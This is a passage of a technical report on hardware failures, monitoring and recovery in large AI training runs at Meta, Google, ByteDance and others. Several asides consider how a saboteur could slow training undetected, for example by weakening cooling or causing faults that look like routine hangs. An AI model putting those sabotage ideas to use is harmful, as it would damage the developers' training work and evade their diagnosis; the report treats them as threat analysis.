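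Meta also chose which 54 days to report and does not explain the choice. Llama 3 needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Meta measured a speed of about 400 trillion operations per second per GPU. At that speed, 16,384 GPUs would need 67 days without interruption, so the 54 days cover at most four fifths of the training. If Meta left out a difficult start, the complete run had more failures than the published rate implies. Salpekar and colleagues give no dates for the larger job, but at their reported rate, 678 interruptions would take about 74 days of running at full size.

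Effective training time does not measure slowdowns, because a job that runs slowly still counts as training. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat. A saboteur who interfered with the cooling could slow a run in the same way without adding to the count of interruptions.

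## Google's reports on training with TPUs

Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips and publishes less about failures than Meta does. For its largest runs, it reports the share of time spent on training but doesn't list interruptions. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) gives failure rates for individual components, but only for TPU v4, a generation from 2021. It also explains how Google's hardware works around a broken part, which GPU clusters handle differently.

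### Cubes joined by optical switches

In a typical GPU cluster, servers exchange data through network switches that read the address on each packet and forward it. TPUs instead pass data directly from chip to chip across a three-dimensional grid. In a recent pod, Google's name for a TPU supercomputer, this grid is a torus, meaning that chips on one edge also connect to chips on the opposite edge. When a chip fails, its neighbors can no longer pass data through it.

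Google therefore builds the grid from blocks it can swap. Each block, called a cube, is one rack of 64 chips arranged four by four by four. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, which run to 48 optical circuit switches that all the cubes in the pod share. Inside each switch, tiny mirrors steer light from one fiber to another. Software can turn the mirrors to make any two cubes neighbors in the grid, wherever they are in the building. Zu and colleagues say the switches and fibers make up less than 5 percent of a pod's capital cost.

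Google's older pods had fixed wiring, so a job needed a contiguous set of chips that were all healthy at once. A TPU v4 pod has 64 cubes of 16 servers each, and its optical switches let a job use any healthy cubes. If each server is up 99 percent of the time, all 16 in a cube are up together about 85 percent of the time (0.99¹⁶), so about 54 cubes would be healthy on average. That is enough for a job on 50 cubes, but all 64 would rarely be healthy at once for a job that needed the whole pod.

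Google leaves spare capacity in its pods for hardware failures. A pod of Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each with 16 cubes to spare. That is one spare for every eight working cubes, a larger reserve than BLOOM's one server in 12.

### Failure rates in a TPU v4 pod

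Zu and colleagues report the share of each type of component that fails on an average day. Multiplying each share by the number of those components in a full pod of 4,096 chips gives the pod's expected daily failures.

| Component | Failing per day | Number in a pod | Failures per pod per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with four TPUs | 0.08% | 1,024 | 0.82 |
| Link cable | 0.005% | 6,144 | 0.31 |
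| Optical switch | 0.04% | 48 | 0.02 |

The cable count covers only the optical links. If the failure rate also applies to the electrical cables inside the racks, the pod has somewhat more cable failures. Based on the figures in the table, a job that uses the whole pod loses a component about every 21 hours and a switch once every 52 days.

This equals one failure per 86,000 chip-hours, close to the 83,000 GPU-hours per interruption in Meta's 32,000-GPU job and better than the 51,000 for Llama 3. The match is partly accidental, because Meta's counts include software bugs and maintenance, which the TPU figures leave out. A TPU v4 also has a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second, well below the 400 trillion that Meta's GPUs sustained, so the same amount of training takes more chips and exposes a run to more failures.

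Zu and colleagues also report system availability of 99.98 percent and hardware outages in about 1 percent of training jobs. Neither number measures how much hardware failures disrupt a large run. Availability measures whether users can get working cubes, but a job can still lose hours of work on a system that is almost always available. The 1 percent is an average over thousands of jobs a day, some of which use less than one cube.

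Faulty CPUs caused almost none of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training, while *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* identifies the servers that control the TPUs as the main availability problem. These findings may be compatible, because such a server also contains memory, a network connection and other parts besides the CPU. Google has not published the breakdown of server failures by component that would settle the question.

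### Replacing a failed cube

Monitoring software on every server continuously checks the chips and their links. When it detects a serious fault, it alerts Borg, the program that assigns Google's jobs to machines. Borg marks the server as unavailable and removes the jobs running on it, after a warning that lets them save a checkpoint if they still can.

Borg then selects a new set of cubes and passes the list to a second program, the Pod Manager. The Pod Manager assigns each cube a position in the grid, works out which faces to connect, and sends commands to the switches for any connections not already in place. For a job on eight cubes, each of the 48 switches must connect eight pairs of ports.

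Once the mirrors are in position, every server runs a small sample workload and checks the quality of its links. If any server fails, Borg starts over with different cubes. Otherwise, the software maps the links between chips to confirm that the grid has the right shape, loads the routing tables and resumes training from the latest checkpoint. The faulty machine goes to repair and must pass further tests before it returns.

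The mirrors in the optical switches move in milliseconds, and Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), says the full reconfiguration of the grid takes around 10 seconds. The job takes much longer to resume. *Gemini 2.5* reports a delay of 10 minutes or more when a job has to wait for healthy machines. The main benefit of the switches is that training can resume before anyone has repaired the broken part.

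### Routing around a failed switch

Spare cubes do not help when an optical switch fails, because every cube in the pod has two links to each switch. Jobs that span several cubes have to route data around the missing connections. Data normally travels along one dimension of the grid at a time. If that route crosses a failed link, the data first takes one step in another dimension and continues along a parallel row whose links still work.

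Google calculates detours around failed switches in advance. On TPU v4, the software loads them when a job starts and keeps them fixed until it ends, so a job that loses a switch midway presumably has to restart before it can use them. Zu and colleagues found that the detours lengthened training steps by 0.5 to 8.6 percent across nine workloads, including 2.6 percent for a language model on 128 chips. A 2.6 percent slowdown throughout a 60-day run would add about a day and a half, but Google prioritizes switch repairs, and fewer than 2 percent of jobs use the detours at any time.

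Losing one switch slows a job only slightly, although the switches look like an attractive target because all the cubes depend on them. The published network tests cover only one failed switch at a time, and several simultaneous failures might slow a job much more or stop it. The Pod Manager is another shared component. Google runs standby copies that take over after a crash, but a bug in the program or an error in the database that describes the pod's wiring would affect every copy.

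### Recovering from copies in memory

For the first Gemini models, Google spread the largest training job over TPU v4 pods in several data centers. Each pod held at least one replica of the model. After a hardware failure, the job copied the model state from the memory of an intact replica instead of reading an old checkpoint from storage. This avoided the slow loading and most of the repeated work. Google also kept a few cubes in each pod as spares.

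In *Gemini*, Google reports that goodput for its largest training job rose from 85 to 97 percent, which cut lost time from 3.6 hours a day to about 43 minutes. Google credits faster recovery than with its earlier PaLM models, but does not say exactly which job or period the 85 percent describes. Some of the gain could also have come from the standby cubes or from Google's efforts to minimize planned interruptions.

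The job can recover from memory as long as one complete copy of the model state survives. A saboteur who destroyed a single pod would leave the state intact elsewhere. Only a fault that hit all the replicas at once, such as a software error that crashed every process, would force the job to restart from a stored checkpoint.

### Continuing on fewer chips

The Gemini 2.5 run was larger still, with several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each. When a fault occurred, the software no longer waited for a replacement. It dropped the affected slice, a group of connected chips, and continued training on the others. *Gemini 2.5* reports that each interruption lost tens of seconds of training time. Until the slice returned, training ran at around 97 percent of its normal throughput.

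Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. At four interruptions an hour, the old method's 10-minute waits would have taken up 40 minutes of every hour. In the actual run, the TPUs spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. Google attributes about half of the remaining 6.6 percent to these reconfigurations, which comes to about two minutes an hour, or the equivalent of four 30-second pauses.

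The other half of the lost time, about 48 minutes a day on average, came from rare cases in which the method failed. Google does not describe these cases, but a saboteur would do far better to find one fault that the recovery software cannot handle than to cause many routine ones. Suppose that a routine fault stops the run for 30 seconds and that the slice returns after 20 minutes (both invented figures). Reduced throughput loses another 3 percent of those 20 minutes, or 36 seconds, for a total of 66 seconds. Delaying the run by one day would take about 1,300 such faults, compared with 180 to 300 on Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

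The interruptions seem too frequent to be explained by the TPU v4 failure rates. At those rates, a run would need about 170,000 chips, or 19 v5p pods, to have two failures an hour. Google has not published the number of pods, but the run probably used fewer. A more likely explanation is that the v5p hardware failed more often than the v4. Gemini 2.5 belonged to the first model family trained on v5p, and new hardware tends to have more early failures, as Meta found with its H100s.

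### Newer pods and larger runs

Google's 2026 publications give more detail on spare capacity than on actual failures. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, calculate that an Ironwood pod has at least 130 of its 144 cubes fully working 95 percent of the time, and at least 125 cubes fully working 99 percent of the time. A cube with one failed chip or link does not count as fully working, although its other chips can still run smaller jobs. Under their model, the figure of 130 implies that around nine cubes are not fully working on average.

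The model assumes that cubes fail independently, so it does not cover a cooling failure or a bad software update that disables many cubes at once.

Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google's design target for the next generation, TPU 8t, is over 97 percent goodput in pods of 9,600 chips. Vahdat also writes that the system can route around faulty links without interrupting a job, which would remove the restart that TPU v4 apparently needed. Broken chips still cause a restart. According to a report by ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, on a presentation at the Hot Chips 2026 conference, the system drops the bad chip, brings in a spare and restores a checkpoint.

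Continuing on fewer chips also has a limit, because the whole run pauses during each reconfiguration. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated much larger runs in which each chip failed once a year on average. Goodput fell from 88 percent with 150,000 chips, when a failure occurred every three and a half minutes, to 58 percent with 1.2 million chips, when one occurred every 26 seconds.

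Google researchers propose dividing the chips into groups that train independently and regularly send parts of their weights to a central program, which merges them without waiting for groups that have failed. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips split into eight groups, goodput was 88 percent. A real model with 5 billion parameters, trained under the same simulated failures, scored about as well on text tests as one trained in the usual way.

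The simulation deliberately assumes a high failure rate, with one failure every three and a half minutes across 150,000 chips. Meta's records imply one interruption per GPU every six to nine years, and at Llama 3's rate a cluster would need about 870,000 GPUs to fail that often. The 88 percent result is therefore not a forecast for a real cluster of 150,000 chips.

### Goodput and effective training time

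Google's own definition of goodput has shifted, which makes it harder to compare with Meta's effective training time. In *Gemini*, goodput is the time spent computing useful new steps, divided by the elapsed time. The 93.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 covers all computation, including repeated work. About 4.5 percent of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks that engineers ordered while debugging the model. Without them, the share is

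0.934 × (1 − 0.045) = 89 percent.

| Run | Share of time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First Gemini models, largest job | 97% | Useful new steps |
| Gemini 2.5 | 93.4% | All computation |
| Gemini 2.5, recalculated | about 89% | Computation without repeats and rollbacks |
| Llama 3 | over 90% | Useful training |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 95–97% | Useful training |

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* lists 97 and 93 percent side by side as similar measures, which suggests a drop of four points between the two Gemini runs. On the 2023 definition the drop is about eight points, though part of it reflects decisions about the model rather than hardware. Meta does not specify whether steps that engineers later discarded count as useful training, so Llama 3's figure may be comparable to either of the two Gemini 2.5 figures. The 93.4 percent figure also counts time spent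 running on fewer chips in full, whereas Douillard and colleagues deduct the missing capacity.

Google has not published the length of its Gemini runs, the number of chips in them, or the number of interruptions, either in total or by cause. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the average loss per interruption, though they can for Meta. *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, 张's Chinese-language account of an interview with Vahdat, reports him as saying that no single cause dominates, because Google would already have found and fixed it. He lists network links, other hardware, compiler bugs, runtime errors and the operating system as causes, and says that every new generation of hardware brings new kinds of failure.

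## Failure statistics from whole clusters

Engineers need data from clusters that run many jobs over many months to tell whether the number of failures in a single training run was typical and how much a few bad machines added to it. These data also cover the small and experimental jobs that reports on flagship models leave out, and a large share of those jobs fail for reasons unrelated to broken hardware.

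### Meta's two research clusters

Kokolis and colleagues analyzed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters that together had about 24,000 A100 GPUs and ran 4 million jobs. The larger cluster, RSC-1, has 16,000 GPUs and serves general research, including language models. RSC-2 has 8,000 and mainly serves computer vision.

Hardware failures affected only 0.2 percent of the jobs on RSC-1, but those jobs accounted for 18.7 percent of the GPU time. Large jobs are the most exposed to failures, and jobs with at least 256 GPUs took up two thirds of the GPU time, while more than 40 percent of jobs used a single GPU. The 18.7 percent includes all the time that the affected jobs ran, which is far more than the time they lost. If a job trained for six days before a GPU failed, all six days are included, even if a checkpoint preserved everything except the last half hour.

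For jobs with 32 or more GPUs, MTTF was inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues give an MTTF of 47.7 days for jobs with 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs with 1,024. They project 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes for 131,072.

The 7.9 hours does not fit their other figures. RSC-1 had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, counting only jobs with more than 128 GPUs. A job with 1,024 GPUs uses 128 servers, so its MTTF should be

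1,000 / (6.5 × 128) = 1.2 days = 29 hours.

The same rate gives 7.2 hours for 4,096 GPUs and 1.8 hours for 16,384, which matches the projection. Kokolis and colleagues also put the MTTF at 4,096 GPUs at around 10 hours, but those jobs should not run longer between failures than jobs a quarter of their size. The 7.9 hours reported for 1,024-GPU jobs may actually be the figure for 4,096-GPU jobs. For 1,024 GPUs, 29 hours is the safer figure.

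RSC-2 had only 2.34 failures per 1,000 server-days, although Meta built it to the same design as RSC-1, with the same GPUs. Staff also replaced GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that RSC-1's jobs put more strain on the hardware. If so, a failure rate measured on one kind of work may be wrong by a factor of almost three for another, even on identical machines.

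On a shared cluster, one job's failure can also delay other jobs. When a large, high-priority job restarts, the scheduler may interrupt smaller jobs to make room for it. One 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, which interrupted other jobs 548 times. Displaced jobs accounted for 16 percent of the computing time that RSC-1 lost to hardware failures. A developer that reserves a cluster for one model avoids this loss.

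### A failure rate that keeps changing

RSC-1 averaged 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, but its 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 over the 11 months. A job as large as Llama 3's, with 2,048 servers, would have failed every 4.7 hours at the lowest rate and every 40 minutes at the highest.

In late 2023, most failures came from a bug in the GPU driver, the software a server uses to control its GPUs. A patch fixed it. In the spring of 2024, the main cause was servers losing access to shared file systems, a problem Meta had just begun to check for. In early summer, faulty network links on a small number of servers raised the failure rate on both clusters.

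The file-system failures show how a change in monitoring can look like a change in reliability. Meta's software runs health checks on every server every five minutes. If it finds a serious fault, such as a GPU that no longer responds, it removes the server immediately and restarts the job elsewhere. For lesser faults, it waits until the job ends before removing the server. Engineers usually add a check after someone reports a problem that the existing checks missed. The recorded failure rate then tends to rise, because the software now counts failures that were probably happening before.

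These swings make sabotage harder to recognize from failure counts. A saboteur who doubled RSC-1's average rate would raise it to 13 failures per 1,000 server-days, still below the level the cluster reached by accident. Engineers would be more likely to notice an unusual pattern of causes or locations than a high total.

### Lemon servers

Kokolis and colleagues use the term "lemon nodes" for servers that repeatedly cause jobs to fail but that health checks and ordinary repairs do not catch. A lemon node can pass every check between failures. When it crashes a job, it becomes free, and the scheduler may assign it another, which it eventually crashes too.

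It takes a long history to tell a defective server from an unlucky one. Meta's engineers used 28 days of data to set thresholds for several warning signs, including the number of different GPU error codes, repair tickets, removals from service and failed jobs. Researchers could also tell the scheduler to avoid particular servers, so the engineers tested whether these exclusions helped identify defective ones. The number of jobs that had excluded a server was only weakly related to its failures. On Lablup's cluster, three servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions, but exclusions may be an unreliable guide to which machines were defective there too.

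The method identified 40 lemons, 24 on RSC-1 and 16 on RSC-2, and more than 85 percent of them failed a later test. GPUs were the most common root cause, at 28 percent, followed by the servers' main memory at 21 percent and PCIe connections at 15 percent. The 24 lemons on RSC-1 made up 1.2 percent of its servers but affected 13 percent of its daily jobs. After Meta began detecting and removing lemons, the share of jobs with 512 or more GPUs that failed fell from 14 to 4 percent. Kokolis and colleagues do not report a control group, so other repairs during the same period may have contributed to the drop.

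Other operators use simpler rules. *Guard* (2026), which describes a system for managing slow and unreliable servers, reports that entering the repair process three times within a week was enough evidence to replace a machine.

An intermittent defect could be more useful to a saboteur than a destroyed server, which a spare would soon replace. A server that passes its checks but fails every few days can stop job after job until the defect is evident from its failure history. Lemon detection limits such attacks, particularly if the saboteur can reach only a few machines.

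### ByteDance's incidents

Wan and colleagues counted incidents in all 778,135 language-model training jobs run on ByteDance's production platform over three months. They report 38,236 explicit failures, which left an error message or exit code, and 5,948 implicit failures, such as hangs, which left neither. Engineers also stopped jobs 9,582 times to change code or data.

Wan and colleagues' detailed list has slightly higher totals, with 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit failures. It has 148 more implicit failures, the same as the number of incidents in which a calculation produced an invalid number, so the lower total probably leaves those out. They do not explain the larger gap in explicit failures. The table uses the detailed list and combines some of the smaller categories.

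| Incident | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| CPU overload | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| CPU out of memory | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Insufficient disk space | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| Storage access error | 2,280 | 4.1% |
| InfiniBand network error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Slowdown or invalid number | 590 | 1.1% |
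| Other explicit failures | 1,423 | 2.6% |

Few of these entries are clearly hardware faults. InfiniBand errors, GPU memory errors, unavailable GPUs and disk faults make up 3.4 percent of the total. Overloaded processors, exhausted memory and full disks account for another 26 percent, and these usually result from how people wrote or configured a job. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, and a CUDA error can come from either a programming mistake or a defective chip.

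The low hardware share does not contradict Meta's figure of 78 percent for Llama 3. Meta classified the unexpected interruptions of one large run by cause, whereas Wan and colleagues listed symptoms, included planned stops, and covered hundreds of thousands of jobs, many of them presumably small tests of unfinished code.

Wan and colleagues traced the causes of 92 incidents from one month in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs, each with one of three ambiguous symptoms. Infrastructure caused 45 of them and the users' own code caused 47. Infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 hangs, but user code caused 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to.

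Code causes so many failures partly because engineers keep changing it. Over months of training, they alter the mix of data, increase the length of text the model can process and add faster versions of individual calculations. Some of these changes contain errors that appear only at full scale. In 19 large jobs, ByteDance resolved 9.2 percent of failures by undoing a recent code change.

One of ByteDance's jobs, on about 1,000 GPUs, went through 28 separate runs in ten days. At RSC-1's average failure rate, 125 servers would have about eight failures in that time, which suggests that people or software caused most of the restarts. ByteDance also holds back non-urgent changes until the next failure, so that a single restart can handle both. An interruption caused by a saboteur could therefore replace a stop that the engineers would have made anyway.

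### Older records from other operators

Three studies cover other companies' clusters, using data from around 2023. The clusters' hardware and recovery software are now dated, but the studies show how widely failure rates differed between operators.

*Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that at Alibaba, 43.4 percent of the tasks in the top 5 percent by resource use ended abnormally. A typical group of 128 GPUs had between one and seven failures a week. With eight GPUs per server, that is 9 to 63 failures per 1,000 server-days, far above Meta's rates.

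He and colleagues report that restarting the system fixed 73 percent of errors, and that 37 percent of cases required taking a server out of service. These shares add up to 110 percent, so the categories must overlap or use different totals. Kim and colleagues cite the 73 percent alongside the 22.7 percent of failures that ByteDance resolved by retrying. Because these two figures differ so much, either one may not be a reliable general estimate of how many failures leave the hardware usable.

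Wang cites another cluster, with roughly 10,000 GPUs, that had 100 to 230 critical failures a week. The table compares these rates with Meta's, assuming eight GPUs per server throughout.

| Record | Failures per 1,000 server-days |
|---|---|
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 |
| Meta, RSC-2 | 2.3 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 3.8 |
| Meta, RSC-1, average | 6.5 |
| Meta, RSC-1, lowest and highest | 2.5–17.5 |
| Alibaba, groups of 128 GPUs | 9–63 |
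| 10,000-GPU cluster cited by Wang | 11–26 |

The operators defined failure differently, which explains some of the gap. Even so, a developer with an average cluster may have several times as many interruptions as Meta's published figures suggest.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studied six months of jobs on two clusters with 4,704 A100s at Shanghai AI Laboratory. About 40 percent of jobs failed. Among the failures it classified, infrastructure caused only 11 percent, but those jobs had used 82 percent of the GPU time. The most frequent failure was a type error, a simple programming mistake, which on average ended a job using 18 GPUs after less than a minute. Faults in the links between GPUs were much rarer, but on average each stopped a job using 800 GPUs after more than 14 hours. Like Meta's 18.7 percent, the 82 percent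 covers the jobs' whole running time, including work saved in checkpoints.

The Shanghai data also include errors with a shared cause, overheating. Training certain small models kept the GPUs so busy that the server room warmed by about 5°C. Overheated GPUs developed link and memory errors, mostly in July 2023, the hottest month on record at the time. The errors became much less frequent after the laboratory improved its cooling. A saboteur who weakened the cooling could cause the same errors on many servers at once, and each would look like an ordinary hardware failure.

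*L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 428 failure reports from a cloud platform between May 2023 and April 2024. The jobs used an average of 941 processors. Hardware was the most common cause of failure, followed by user mistakes, but the paper withholds the exact shares. About 21 percent of the failures happened while a job was starting and 74 percent during training. The sample probably understates user mistakes, because customers usually tried to solve problems themselves before reporting them.

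*SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan, restarting the server cleared most faults within minutes. Only three faults required the vendor to replace hardware, but those replacements took days to weeks. Such waits would set back a developer with few spares much more than the failures themselves.

### Memory errors on the H100 and the A100

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Story of Two GPUs*, analyzed error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. It found that H100s have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s, a result Kim and colleagues cite to show that failures will become more common. Researchers across the United States use Delta for many kinds of scientific computing, and about three quarters of its jobs run on a single GPU.

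The comparison is based on 58 memory errors. The A100s had 34 in 895 days, or one per 283,000 GPU-hours, and the H100s had 24 in 146 days, or one per 89,000. The H100 rate was about 3.2 times the A100 rate, but this is a rough estimate. If errors occur at random, counts this small are compatible with a true ratio anywhere between about 1.9 and 5.4, so the H100s in this system probably do have more memory errors per GPU.

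Per gigabyte of memory, the H100s had errors only about a third more often than the A100s. There were so few errors that chance alone could explain the difference. Cui and colleagues suggest that the newer memory's lower voltage and poorer heat dissipation may also contribute. The hardware's age may also matter, because the H100 data cover less than five months of early operation, while the A100 data cover two and a half years.

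Other parts of the H100 were much more reliable. The A100s had 3,857 errors in the GPU system processor, a small chip that takes over some of the driver's work, and 1,922 errors in the links between GPUs. The H100s had three system processor errors and no link errors. The H100s ran for less than a quarter as many GPU-hours, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Delta's H100s also share a module with the server's main processor. This design, which Meta's H100 servers did not use, may have prevented some connection faults.

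Meta's records are a further reason not to apply the ratio to large training runs. High-bandwidth memory interrupted Llama 3's training 72 times, or once per 295,000 GPU-hours. That is about the same as the rate of memory errors on Delta's A100s and less than a third of the rate on its H100s. Meta counted only errors that stopped the job, and its GPUs had somewhat less memory than Delta's H100s, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, Meta's records don't suggest that memory errors are three times as disruptive in practice on H100s as on A100s.

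### Why causes are hard to establish

Many failures never get a reliable explanation. A communication timeout, for example, shows that a data exchange between GPUs did not finish, but not what caused the failure.

A broken cable, a crashed process or a programming mistake that makes two GPUs start their exchanges in a different order can cause a timeout. Of the 12 common failure symptoms that Kokolis and colleagues list, timeouts are one of only two that can originate in the user's program, the system software or the hardware.

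They recommend working by elimination when a symptom has several possible causes. For example, if every GPU started an exchange and none finished it, engineers examine the network traffic to find the message that never arrived. The diagnostic software that Salpekar and colleagues describe automates much of the search for hangs. At the cloud platform in the L4 study, engineers still had to read logs manually in 90 percent of cases, and one job could produce several terabytes of logs a day.

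Statistics on the causes of job failures depend on rules of thumb. Kokolis and colleagues attributed a failed job to hardware if a health check had found a fault in the job's last ten minutes or in the five minutes after it ended. Coincidental matches should be rare, since fewer than 1 percent of successful jobs had a failed check. But the rule misses any fault that the checks don't cover, and many hardware failures on both clusters had no identified cause.

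Two ByteDance lists show how much the choice of categories can affect failure statistics. GPU memory errors make up 0.3 percent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted. In an earlier ByteDance classification, which Lablup reproduces, they were the largest category, at 38.9 percent. The earlier list covers different clusters and a different period, but a hundredfold difference in the hardware itself is implausible. More likely, the newer list classifies many memory faults as CUDA errors because engineers saw that symptom first.

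A wrong diagnosis can cause further delay because, as Wang notes, engineers may restart the job on the same faulty machine or load a corrupted checkpoint. A saboteur could exploit this by causing faults that surface as hangs or timeouts. ByteDance had 5,506 hangs in three months, so its engineers would have little reason to be suspicious of one more.

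## Measured recovery times and tests of faster recovery

The time a job loses to failures depends on how often it fails and how long each recovery takes. Several teams have timed each stage of recovery, and some have deliberately caused failures in their own jobs to test faster recovery methods. These tests used between six and 98,000 GPUs.

### Recovery time by stage

Two studies measured which stages of an ordinary restart take longest. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system developed mainly at Alibaba, gives average times for 8,192-GPU production jobs at a large cloud provider. Salpekar and colleagues timed restarts at several sizes up to 98,000 GPUs.

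| Stage | 8,192 GPUs | 98,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the old job | 31 seconds | not listed |
| Finding replacement machines | 90 seconds | up to 5 minutes without standbys |
| Loading the checkpoint | 94 seconds | no separate figure |
| Connecting the GPUs | 65 seconds | about 200 seconds |
| Warm-up or first step | 108 seconds | about 200 seconds |
| Total | 6.5 minutes | up to 10 minutes |

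The 10-minute total probably assumes that standbys are available. With a five-minute search for machines, the stages in the right-hand column would already add up to almost 12 minutes.

Connecting the GPUs is the stage whose duration grows most clearly with job size. At Meta it took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, so six times as many GPUs took almost 12 times as long. Software also affects connection time. Meta had modified Nvidia's communication library to start faster, while the cloud provider's job took 65 seconds to connect half as many GPUs as Meta connected in 17 seconds. Loading the program and the checkpoint took about the same time at every job size.

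Salpekar and colleagues warn that the time some stages take varies a lot from one restart to the next, and that they lacked the resources to repeat the largest tests. The figures for 98,000 GPUs are therefore single measurements, and the true averages could differ noticeably.

Both totals understate the delay because they leave out the work the job has to repeat after loading a checkpoint. Lao and colleagues also assume that engineers find the faulty machine instantly.

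### Continuing without the failed replica

At 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, so a 10-minute restart each time would leave less than half the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore built a system in which, when one replica fails, the others keep working while it restarts.

The 98,000-GPU test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread over four buildings. Each replica fitted inside one building, because messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. At the end of each step, GPUs in the same position in every replica exchange gradients. With Nvidia's library, the GPUs control these exchanges, which is fast but makes it hard to drop a participant. Meta wrote a replacement in which CPUs keep the list of participants and the GPUs only move the data. In tests with up to 16 participants, the replacement was about as fast as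 Nvidia's library.

When a GPU fails, its partners in the other replicas wait for data that never arrives. After 60 seconds they time out and remove the failed replica from the list. By then, some GPUs may have finished their exchange and others not, so the lead GPU in each healthy replica checks whether the rest have finished. If they all have, the replica updates its weights; otherwise it discards its gradients and repeats the step. A replica that falls behind in this way catches up later by the same method as the failed one.

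The damaged replica meanwhile gets a new server and restarts all 8,192 of its GPUs. This still takes about 10 minutes, but the other 11 replicas keep training, so the job runs at eleven twelfths of its normal speed.

The returning replica then has to catch up with a model that is constantly changing. Suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100. The returning replica copies the weights and optimizer state from the end of step 99, which the healthy replicas' servers hold in main memory. It has about 20 seconds to do this, while the others compute step 100. When all 12 replicas exchange gradients, the returning one contributes zeros. They all receive the same sum and apply the same update, so they start step 101 with identical weights.

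With many small replicas, a failure removes less computing power, but every replica needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise.

### The 98,000-GPU test

Meta ran the full-scale test once, for a short time, on a model with several trillion parameters. Salpekar and colleagues killed one replica and measured two stalls. The first lasted about three minutes, from the failure until the remaining replicas had repeated the interrupted step. The second added 100 seconds when the replica rejoined, because the next step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds. The two stalls total about 4.7 minutes.

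The paper nevertheless gives a total of about three minutes, down from 10. That figure fits only if one subtracts two delays that the engineers traced and say they can prevent. One was a bug that rebuilt the connections unnecessarily and cost 45 seconds. The other 45 seconds came from equipment that smooths the cluster's power consumption, which reacted when all 98,000 GPUs stopped at once. Without these delays, the total would be

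180 − 90 + 100 = 190 seconds, or just over three minutes.

Meta planned to repeat the test when enough GPUs were free again. The measured result is 4.7 minutes. The estimate that the method would raise effective training time from 44 to 80 percent depends on the predicted result of three minutes, which has not yet been measured.

However, the comparison with 10 minutes understates the improvement, because the stalls in the test include a minute of detection and a repeated step, whereas the 10 minutes cover only the restart. Detection could also become faster, since the test used a simple timer because Meta had not yet connected its diagnostic software for hangs. That software failed to trace 2.2 percent of deliberately caused hangs to a single server, usually because it could not determine whether the sender or the receiver of a message was at fault.

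Removing replicas makes some steps use less data than others, which might harm the model. The full-scale run was too short to show whether it does, so Salpekar and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 3 billion active parameters, on 256 GPUs and 500 billion tokens. In the harshest version, three replicas at a time were missing for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The models' error fluctuated more during the failures, but their final error and their scores on coding, mathematics and reasoning tests were indistinguishable from those of an uninterrupted run. Temporarily lowering the learning rate while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations. Developers routinely choose training settings on small models and apply them to large ones, but nobody has checked whether this result holds for a model with trillions of parameters.

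### How ByteDance finds and removes faulty machines

ByteDance's ByteRobust system restarts the whole job after a failure and is designed to keep every stage of the restart short. A monitoring program on each server checks the network connections every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 seconds and the operating system every two seconds.

If a check points clearly to one machine, the software removes it and restarts the job. In 19 large jobs, this resolved about a third of failures. If the cause is unclear, the software tests the GPUs and the network, then restarts the job, then undoes recent code changes.

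When all of this fails, Wan and colleagues use a kind of group testing, which only 1.2 percent of failures in the 19 jobs needed. Suppose machine 13 is faulty in a set of 24 machines numbered 0 to 23. The software divides the machines into six groups of four consecutive machines and reruns a shortened version of the job on each group. The group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The software then regroups all the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both. The procedure assumes a single faulty machine, which matches ByteDance's experience, but two faulty machines could leave up to four suspects.

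A hang leaves no error message, so the software records which function each process is executing and compares the results. Most healthy processes are waiting at the same point, so the software treats those waiting elsewhere as possibly faulty and removes the whole group of machines they share. In one case it removed six machines and restarted training on standbys. While training continued, engineers tested the six machines for several days and found that two had defective GPUs.

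The table compares how long incidents took to resolve in two jobs on 9,600 GPUs with how long they take to resolve using stress tests, the usual way to find faulty machines.

| Symptom | ByteRobust, average | ByteRobust, longest | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory error | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
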